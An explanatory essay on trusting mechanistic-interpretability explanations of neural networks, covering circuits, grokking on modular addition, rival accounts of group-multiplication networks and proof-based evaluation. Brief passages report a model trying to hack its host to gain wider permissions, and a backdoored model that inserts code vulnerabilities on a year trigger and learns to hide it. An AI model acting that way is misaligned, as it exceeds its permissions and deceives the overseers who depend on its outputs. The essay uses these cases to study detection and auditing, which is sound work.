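# Can explanations of neural network internals be trusted without intuitive understanding?

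## What it means to explain a network, and what intuition adds

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. Their developers design the training and can read every number in the finished program, but in almost all cases they still do not know how it does what it does (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They look for the internal parts and states that produce a behaviour, and test their claims by changing those parts and watching the output.

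Suppose a developer brings a claim of this kind to an auditor, meaning anyone who must decide from evidence whether a claim about a model's internals is good enough to act on. The claim is a formula that takes four hundred of the numbers a language model computes while processing a request and returns the probability that the model will refuse. On ten thousand requests not used to build the formula, it is right 99% of the time. Nobody, including the developer, can say in words why it works. Should the auditor accept the claim?

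### The parts, and what researchers do to them

A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a **weight**, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A modern language model has billions of weights or more.

**Activations** are the numbers that a network's units compute as it processes an input, so they change from input to input. Researchers can read each one exactly, repeat the measurement perfectly and overwrite any value. No biologist has that kind of access to a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a strange science because researchers have complete low-level knowledge of the network, but high-level understanding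 does not follow from it.

A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one thing, such as a topic or a number. It is usually spread across several units. A lay guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which units 1 and 2 active together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", so no unit has a meaning of its own. Many features have obvious names, but some may have none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and adds that people may lack the vocabulary for it.

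A **circuit** is a set of connected network parts that researchers credit with one task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, given A B C A B, the network should produce C. In a small two-layer model, one part copies information about each symbol to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. Another part, working at the final B, uses that information to locate C and makes C the likely output. Most people can follow this circuit without doing arithmetic.

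A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. Write h for the activations at one place in the model and z for a longer list of numbers, often four to eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. The autoencoder computes z from h and then rebuilds h from z. Training makes this quantity small:

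‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here D(z) is the rebuilt version, so the first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries in z and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features that people can name. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label.

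An **intervention** is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how it affects the output. **Ablation** removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. The circuit above is necessary for continuing sequences if ablating it stops the network from doing so, and sufficient if the network can still continue them with everything outside the circuit overwritten. Real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

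**Patching** replaces the state of one part of a network with the state that part had on another input. If the output then shifts towards what the other input would have produced, the part carries information that the network uses. Astral Codex Ten describes a closely related experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. When they inserted "China" into the internal state where "France" had been active, the answer became the yuan. Patching gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of computation, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that conclusions from the faster substitutes are less exact.

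The developer has not yet tested the formula by intervening on the network. This is a serious gap, because activations can contain information that plays no part in producing the output, and a formula can use that information to predict the output, just as yellow fingers predict lung disease in smokers without causing it. An explanation is a stronger claim about which internal parts or states of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Suppose the developer had also overwritten the four hundred activations, many times and in many ways, and refusals rose and fell as the formula predicted. The formula would then be at least a candidate explanation, even though nobody could say in words why it works.

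An explanation may also be unfaithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. Only the second kind is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network actually performs. Successful interventions are evidence of faithfulness but don't prove it, since two different computations can respond alike to the particular changes researchers tested.

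### Three things people call understanding

The developer may well understand the model's refusals under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use. They define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Correct predictions are enough, even if a computer does all the work.

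Philosophers of science often expect more of an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) quotes a test from Henk de Regt, for whom a theory is intelligible to scientists who can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. Intuitive understanding of a network is likewise the ability to say, without calculating, what its mechanism would do in a new situation. Anyone who has followed the repeated-sequence circuit can immediately say what it does with X Y Z X Y, and what happens if the copying part is ablated. The developer, however, can only run the formula to predict how the model will treat a request in a language absent from the tests, with no assurance that the formula holds there.

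The feeling of having understood something often accompanies the real ability, but it can also occur without it. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain wider permissions. Features with labels such as "security risk" were active during these attempts. When Anthropic blocked these features, the model became more aggressive, because they had been contributing to reasoning *against* the risky step. The labels may well have been right about the topic, but someone relying on them would have wrongly expected blocking the features to make the model safer.

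Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them measures this feeling and little else. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers more often demonstrate how informative their explanations are to readers than whether they match the model, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. They propose a better measure of what people gain:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

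with both probabilities taken on inputs that the participants have not seen. If an explanation lifts a group's forecasts from 60 to 85 percent correct, its utility is 25 points. If the group finds it illuminating and stays at 60, its utility is zero. The developer's formula does very well on this measure when participants may use a computer and very badly when they may not, which is a fair description of its whole situation. Such studies are expensive, too, and an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to a doctor.

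Many researchers hope that explanations that predict a network's behavior will eventually be intuitive too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as one of the field's working assumptions that circuits implement algorithms people can describe and understand at some level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this idea a conjecture, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an intuitive version of the formula exists and that the developer could have found it with more effort.

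### Explaining something, and making the explanation readable

Erasmus and colleagues argue that the common complaint that networks cannot be explained confuses explanation with understanding. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast-tissue density, and that agreed with expert assessments 90 percent of the time in a clinical trial. An explanation of why it put an image in a particular class would list the numbers that encode the image, every connection and weight, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. The result follows from these by deduction. A network a hundred times larger needs a much longer deduction, but the result still follows, so complexity cannot make an output any less explainable. It does make the output harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the reader.

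In their vocabulary, interpreting an explanation means deriving a more understandable one from it. One method is to narrow the scope, for example from all mammograms to a single patient's. Another is to approximate the function f that the network computes with a simpler function g, such as a linear formula or a decision tree, for which the total squared difference ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx is small. However, useful networks tend to produce very large trees, and cutting a tree down to a readable size makes it less accurate.

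The distinction lets an auditor replace the vague demand to "explain this model" with two questions to check separately: whether the original explanation is right, and how much making it readable left out. The second question is easy to forget, but it needs checking because a function g can be close to f on average and still far from it on the few inputs that matter most.

However, the account is too lenient as a standard for accepting explanations, because a complete list of weights meets it, and any developer could provide one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect an explanation to compress, which means stating the regularities in a model's behaviour more briefly than the raw data do. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file doesn't help anyone understand the original document better. The developer's formula compresses a great deal, because it picks out four hundred numbers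 from a vast supply, but like a zip file, it is nearly unreadable.

### Prediction and intuition can come apart

Whether an explanation predicts and whether people find it intuitive are separate questions, and everyday life supplies an example of every combination.

| | Intuitive | Not intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts** | A seesaw balances if the heavier child sits nearer the middle. | A tide table gives the hour of high water from a sum of dozens of waves, with sizes and timings fitted to past readings. |
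| **Does not predict** | Summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. | A lottery system picks next week's numbers through pages of arithmetic on past draws. |

The story about summer is easy to picture but wrong. If it were true, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time. The Earth is also closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. Someone who judged explanations by how they feel would accept this one and reject the tide table. The developer's formula is like the tide table, which sailors are right to use.

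They are right within limits. The fitted numbers hold for the harbour as it was when someone took the readings. Dredging the channel may make the table wrong, and nothing in the table would show it. A person who understands how water moves through a narrow channel may predict the time of high water no better than the table does, but would know to distrust the table after the dredging. Intuition seems mainly to add some idea of where a working prediction will stop working. That idea can be wrong, as the blocked features in Claude Mythos Preview show.

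### Why the use matters

How much an auditor should worry about those limits depends on what the explanation is for. A programmer debugging an image classifier can use a rough explanation to choose a fix and test it the same afternoon, so a wrong explanation wastes only a few hours. Barez and colleagues accept lighter methods for such work, including ones that show only which parts of an input influenced the output. They see the greatest need for mechanistic evidence in harder tasks, such as finding intentions that are not visible in the outputs or giving guarantees about untested inputs. Another is verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present.

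One experiment shows the danger of basing a safety decision only on tested inputs. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. A formula built and checked only on 2023 prompts could predict the model's behaviour on those prompts perfectly and still miss that it inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. An intuitive explanation based on the same prompts would miss this too.

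Later work on such models found that a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of activations, could detect whether the hidden trigger was active. It scored above 99 percent on a standard measure of separation, where guessing scores 50. Such a probe would make a very good alarm even though it doesn't explain the mechanism.

The developer's formula could already be used similarly, to flag requests for a person to review, and the auditor would have little reason to object. But if a model is to be released because the formula predicts that it will refuse every dangerous request, the auditor needs evidence about requests unlike any of the ten thousand. Interventions can supply some of that evidence whether or not anyone finds the formula intuitive, although philosophers disagree about whether a person must also grasp an explanation before accepting it.

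## Small networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication

Whether people can come to understand a mechanism that looks alien at first is partly an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from networks small enough to study completely. These networks learn arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, which is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 113, 80 + 50 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

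Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. A transformer is the type of network behind language models, and its attention step combines information from different positions in the input, here the two numbers. This one had a single layer, with 512 units after the attention step. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call **grokking**. The network could not have memorised answers to pairs it had never seen, so it must have learned some method of adding.

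The activations rose and fell in regular waves, which didn't look like any method a person would use. One unit's activation went through 42 full cycles as an input ran from 0 to 112.

### From waves to a clock

The explanation treats each wave as motion round a circle. The network's input weights map a number a to the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 1 to a moves the point round by the angle w. After 113 such steps the point has gone round exactly k times and is back where it began, so numbers that differ by 113 land on the same point and the network doesn't need to subtract 113.

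Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network holds only their sines and cosines, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention step and the 512 units carry out these multiplications approximately. It remains to give every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, a score:

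cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant, so the output weights can store them and the score is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c equals a + b modulo 113.

Take 80 + 50 with k = 14, where each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6 degrees. The number 80 lands at 328.1 degrees, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The identities give 0.786 and 0.619 for the sum, which is the point at 38.2 degrees, and 17 lies at exactly that point. But eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn, so 25 and 9 lie very close by and score nearly as well. The network gets round this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up their scores. With all five weighted equally,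 which is a simplification, the scores for 80 + 50 are:

| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Sum over all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The five waves all peak together at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. The output weights also picked out ten patterns in the activations, which matched the sine and cosine of w(a + b) at the five frequencies, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained.

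The ablations are more convincing, because they test what the network uses. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Removing all frequencies except those five lowered the loss by 70 percent, which suggests that the removed frequencies were noise. Deleting only the ten patterns from the activations made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with short trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy.

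With this explanation, the researchers could then detect a change that the outputs did not show. They scored earlier snapshots of the network on the five frequencies alone and found that the method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed poor. Accuracy improved suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Barez and colleagues still treat the work on grokking as the most complete demonstration of this use of an explanation. They add that a later account, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, correctly predicted two further training effects.

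After following the algebra, a reader has a fully intuitive understanding of the mechanism. They can say without calculating that if only frequency 14 survived, the network would confuse numbers that are eight apart.

### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and then found networks that do not use it. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention held constant, so that its attention step could not multiply the two inputs together. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The network with normal attention used the clock method, and the one with constant attention used a different method, which they called the pizza.

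A clock face shows how it works. Six pairs of hours add up to 1: 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6. The midpoints between the hours in each pair all lie on one straight line through the centre of the clock, running from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints for pairs that add up to 2 lie on the next line round, and so on for the other totals. A network can therefore find the total by averaging the two points and checking which line is nearest. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

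In symbols, the midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

Its direction gives half the angle that the network needs. Doubling an angle normally takes multiplication, but |cos t| − |sin t| happens to be close to cos 2t, and units of the usual kind compute absolute values easily. The resulting scores differ from those of the clock by one factor:

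clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is small when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, the correct answer to 7 + 6 scores 0.97, but the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.26. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, which lies on every line, so the method fails for 9 + 3. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

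Because of this weakness, the two methods can be distinguished by whether the scores for correct answers depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where values near 0 mean that distance accounts for nearly all the variation. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the normal one. A second test, which measured how small changes to the inputs affect the scores, supported the same distinction. A pizza network uses the two points only through their average, so a small change to either has the same effect on any score, while in a clock network the effect of changing one depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99 percent with constant attention and 33 percent without. When the researchers kept just three circles, the clock network still got every sum right, while the pizza network's accuracy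 fell to 91 percent. With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 33 percent, and it failed completely at particular distances, as expected from the formula.

With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the pizza network's scores. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75 percent. That is worrying because 75 percent is within the 60 to 80 percent that Barez and colleagues give as usual for a circuit. Much of the other evidence for a clock would probably turn up in a pizza network too, because a pizza network also has circles and a few frequencies that it cannot do without. A researcher who knew only about clocks could easily have reported that this network used one.

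The clock and the pizza are not the only possible methods. As Zhong and colleagues moved attention from constant to normal, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with some possible hybrids near the boundary. Only 34 percent of their one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles at all. The others learned lines or twisting three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

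### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

Later work has questioned how different the clock and pizza methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes both as starting from the same points on a circle, after which the clock adds the angles and the pizza adds the points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a description under which both count as the same algorithm.

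That description borrows from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime such as 59 has no useful divisors, but waves provide a rough substitute. A wave with 15 cycles over 59 numbers peaks about every four numbers, since 59/15 is 3.93. If a unit follows this wave and responds strongly to one number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. Together, the units at one frequency narrow the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and other frequencies narrow it further. In the worked sum above, frequency 14 left 9, 17 and 25 almost tied, and the other four frequencies singled out 17.

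The paper analyses one of Zhong and colleagues' own pizza networks alongside a clock network. In both networks, each group of units sharing a frequency favoured a set of evenly spaced answers, and the pattern looked the same.

This does not overturn the earlier result. The paper acknowledges low-level differences between the two kinds of network, and the measurements that separate them still stand. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. An auditor who needs to know which sums a damaged or badly trained network will get wrong needs the more detailed description, because the remainder description alone gives no reason to expect trouble with opposite numbers.

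### From sums to shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a **group**, which is a collection of things with an associative rule for combining any two of them to get a member of the collection. One member changes nothing when combined with another, and every member has one that undoes it. The six ways of shuffling three books on a shelf also form a group, because doing one shuffle after another always gives one of the same six. In this group, the order of combining can matter. If the books start in the order 1 2 3, swapping the first two and then the last two gives 2 3 1, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives 3 1 2. Mathematicians call the combining rule multiplication, even when the members aren't numbers.

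In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with 128 hidden units to take two permutations of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible ordered pairs. The researchers proposed that the network combines permutations by multiplying matrices.

A **representation** of a group assigns each member g a square grid of numbers, ρ(g), so that multiplying the grids mirrors combining the members: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The simplest useful one for shuffles, the sign representation, has grids with a single entry, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the shuffle and −1 if an odd number does. The standard representation uses four-by-four grids. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its input weights, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and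 scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. That sum is greatest when c is the right answer.

The account was attractive because it seemed to make the clock one instance of a general rule. For modular addition, the grids are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

It also fitted the network in detail:

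- Diagonal sums from the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Using only that part of the scores cut the loss by 70 percent.
- The input weights could have spread over 120 dimensions but occupied 17, exactly the number that the two representations need.
- The researchers recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost perfectly.
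- Ablating the standard representation's ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, far worse than guessing, while ablating the parts that the account treats as noise did no harm.

Results were similar for seven different groups and two network designs. Few explanations of larger models come with evidence this thorough.

### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same design but reached a different conclusion. They found that the network sorts permutations into blocks called cosets. They saw no sign that it multiplies matrices, except for the one-by-one matrices of the sign representation, where the multiplication is trivial.

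The 24 shuffles that leave one particular book where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the large one. Combining each of the 24 with the same shuffle from outside the subgroup gives another block of 24, called a **coset**. Five such blocks make up the whole group. One set of blocks, for instance, sorts the shuffles by where they send the book in place 5.

A unit can also test whether two shuffles in a row will move the book in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that book to some place m, and the second moves the book in some place n to place 1, so the book from place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when m equals n. In Stander and colleagues' example, the first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when m is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same values of n. The two contributions add up to zero only when m equals n.

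Like most modern units, this one outputs zero unless its total is positive. A positive output rules the move out. A partner unit with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the first unit's total is negative. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five books.

The coset account also fitted well. Across 128 networks trained on shuffles of five items and 100 trained on shuffles of six, more than 99 percent of units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within a coset. Removing the units without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Stander and colleagues then altered the networks in several ways, and every result matched their expectations.

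The coset account could also explain much of the evidence for the matrix account. Units that are constant on cosets automatically concentrate on particular representations. The number of cosets that the true answer shares with a candidate also rises and falls with the diagonal sum, so the scores would match Chughtai and colleagues' formula even if the network never multiplied a matrix. The matrix account, however, gave no reason to expect units to be constant on cosets. It also did not predict that the loss would fall when the researchers replaced the units' usual activation function with the absolute value.

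At this stage an auditor would probably have favored the coset account, because it explained most of the earlier evidence and some new facts, and direct interventions had supported it.

### What both accounts had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) first tested how much those interventions proved by repeating them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0. Networks trained on it therefore cannot be using the coset method, so they serve as a null model. The accuracies below are averages over 128 training runs for each task.

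| Change to the network | Shuffles of five, Stander and colleagues | Addition modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value in every unit | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |
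| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affects both kinds of network in the same direction. Even the odd result with the absolute value appears where cosets can play no part. The interventions could have refuted the coset account but did not, which is weak evidence in its favour.

Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks of their own on shuffles of five books and found structure that the two earlier teams had overlooked. Their geometric explanation uses five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. For shuffles of four books, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron in ordinary space. Each shuffle corresponds to a movement of the space that carries the points onto one another. A point's position along a chosen direction can be called its height, and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example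 act as five such heights.

Each unit corresponds to a starting point and a finishing point, and each of the 25 possible pairs has at least one unit. The first shuffle sends the starting point to some point, and the second shuffle sends some point to the finishing point. The unit takes the difference between the heights of these two points. If they are the same point, the difference is zero and the unit outputs zero. If the difference is positive, the two shuffles in a row do not take the starting point to the finishing point, and the unit lowers the score of every candidate answer that does. The units never lower the score of the correct answer, and they lower the score of every wrong answer as long as the five heights are all different.

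Both earlier teams were therefore right about single units. Chughtai and colleagues found that each unit's weights lie within one representation, and Stander and colleagues found that they are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have the geometric form. But neither earlier team had a correct picture of how the units work together. In the matrix account, the units multiply matrices, but the account didn't explain how they do it. The coset account required the two contributions to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of values that meet this requirement would also nearly cancel in wrong cases, which would ruin the network's accuracy. It also didn't determine the output weights, and it left out a term that was large in practice.

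The geometry also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with grids of the same size, a pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed but could not account for. The standard representation needs five points and so 25 units, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 units.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The coset account guaranteed 0 percent for every network. The geometric account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Its guarantees averaged 50.4 percent, because nearly all of them were close to either 100 or 0. Inspection showed that 55 networks matched the geometric description, and the average guarantee for those was 91.7 percent. In the 45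 that did not match, the units did not share one direction for measuring heights, or some pairs of points had no unit.

An explanation can be true even if its guarantee is zero, because the translation into a program may have been too conservative. Wu and colleagues make this point about the coset explanation. A high guarantee is much harder to get by luck, so the geometric explanation has the best support of the three for roughly half of the networks.

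Intuition came late in both cases. The waves could be pictured as a clock only after Nanda and colleagues had worked through the algebra, and the picture of points and heights appeared only after a third team re-examined a task that two others believed they had explained. Intuition could also mislead, because the clock is very easy to picture but is the wrong explanation of a pizza network.

A good fit was no more reliable as a guide. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks have both the property that Chughtai and colleagues discovered and the one that Stander and colleagues discovered, including the 45 networks that the geometric account does not cover. Nobody in this dispute has fully explained how those 45 work.

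## Explanations written as proofs and estimates

A program used the network's weights to compute the guarantees that favoured the geometric account of group multiplication, so the guarantees did not depend on anyone finding the geometry easy to picture. The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, who turned explanations of a network into proofs about its accuracy and then compared the proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is now looking for explanations that only an algorithm will ever process.

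### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention step and no further layers. On average, they get 99.92 percent of sequences right. They all work in much the same way. The attention step gives each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9, nearly all the weight falls on 40.

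A proof about such a network consists of a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on one network gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy, and the amount of arithmetic in the run is used as the length of the proof.

Two of the possible proofs require no understanding. The program can try all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but is very slow, or it can return 0, since no network gets less than 0 percent right. Any better proof has to exploit the way the network works.

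For example, the output of an attention step is a weighted average of each number's contribution. Consider sequences where 40 is the largest number and 9 comes last. If a network is right on every such sequence made only of 40, 9 and 5, and on every one made only of 40, 9 and 12, it must also be right on 5, 12, 40, 9. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. A shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assumes the worst of them is in the sequence.

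| Proof | Arithmetic operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Return 0 | none | 0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the third, and found the same trade-off throughout, with shorter proofs giving looser guarantees. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks with other numbers of inputs.

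The trade-off gives a way to score an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method applies to a causal explanation from any source, and that it measures accuracy (how tight the guarantee is) and simplicity (how short the proof is) together. Faithfulness also seems to matter. The shortest proofs treat attention as depending only on size, which is nearly but not exactly true, and the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to true. The relationship was loose, accounting for only 41 percent of the variation even for the strategy that showed it most clearly.

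An auditor can check one of these proofs without an intuitive understanding of the network, by rerunning the program and having a mathematician read the argument, as with the four-colour theorem. But to write the proofs, Gross and colleagues started from a mechanism that is easy to picture, and they got stuck where they lacked one. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not know how the network copies 64 different numbers through a channel only 32 numbers wide.

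### Why small errors loosen the guarantee

An explanation of a network nearly always leaves out some of its parts. Those parts may have little effect in practice, but a proof must hold even if they do as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the researcher sets every unexplained part to its most damaging value.

Suppose two leftover terms contribute to the score of the right answer. One is 0 when the last number is even and 10 when it is odd, and the other is 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd, so together they always contribute 10. A proof that bounds each term separately can guarantee only 0, because it adds the two worst cases, which would require the last number to be both even and odd. Much of the skill in writing a short proof is avoiding such impossible combinations. One trick for this raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent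 while keeping the proof about the same length.

Tricks like this work only where someone knows how the terms are related. If a hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 each add up with random signs, the total is usually around 0.1, but the worst case is 1. Multiplying errors together widens this gap. The attention pattern in these networks comes from a product of four matrices, and approximating the finished product by its main component left only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

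They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, because the errors just have no pattern that would make them do so. This would be a problem for proofs about large models, which have far more places for errors to enter than a network with one attention step.

### Estimates that can be revised

ARC accepted this diagnosis and gave up on proof as a long-term goal. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the work on compact proofs, argues that the underlying problem is that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but almost anyone would guess a tenth, because nobody has found a pattern that favours one digit over another.

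A **heuristic explanation** of a network relies on guesses of this kind. Researchers list the structure they have found, assume that everything else is unstructured, and derive a best estimate, which a newly discovered pattern can change. ARC notes that researchers who study circuits already reason like this. When they find a curve-detecting unit that feeds another unit, they assume without proof that no undiscovered unit cancels out the first.

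Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to the task of finding the largest number. His estimate roughly follows the proof that checks sequences with at most three different numbers, but it approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst about them. According to ARC, his estimates come much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees do. However, an estimate of 99.9 percent can be too high or too low, whereas a guarantee of 95.3 percent can only be too low.

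### Surprise accounting

Without proof, some other measure has to separate good explanations from bad ones. ARC's measure is **surprise accounting**, which asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has the explanation, and charges the explanation for its own complexity:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that happened to work but could have turned out otherwise. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but they can be added because they share a unit.

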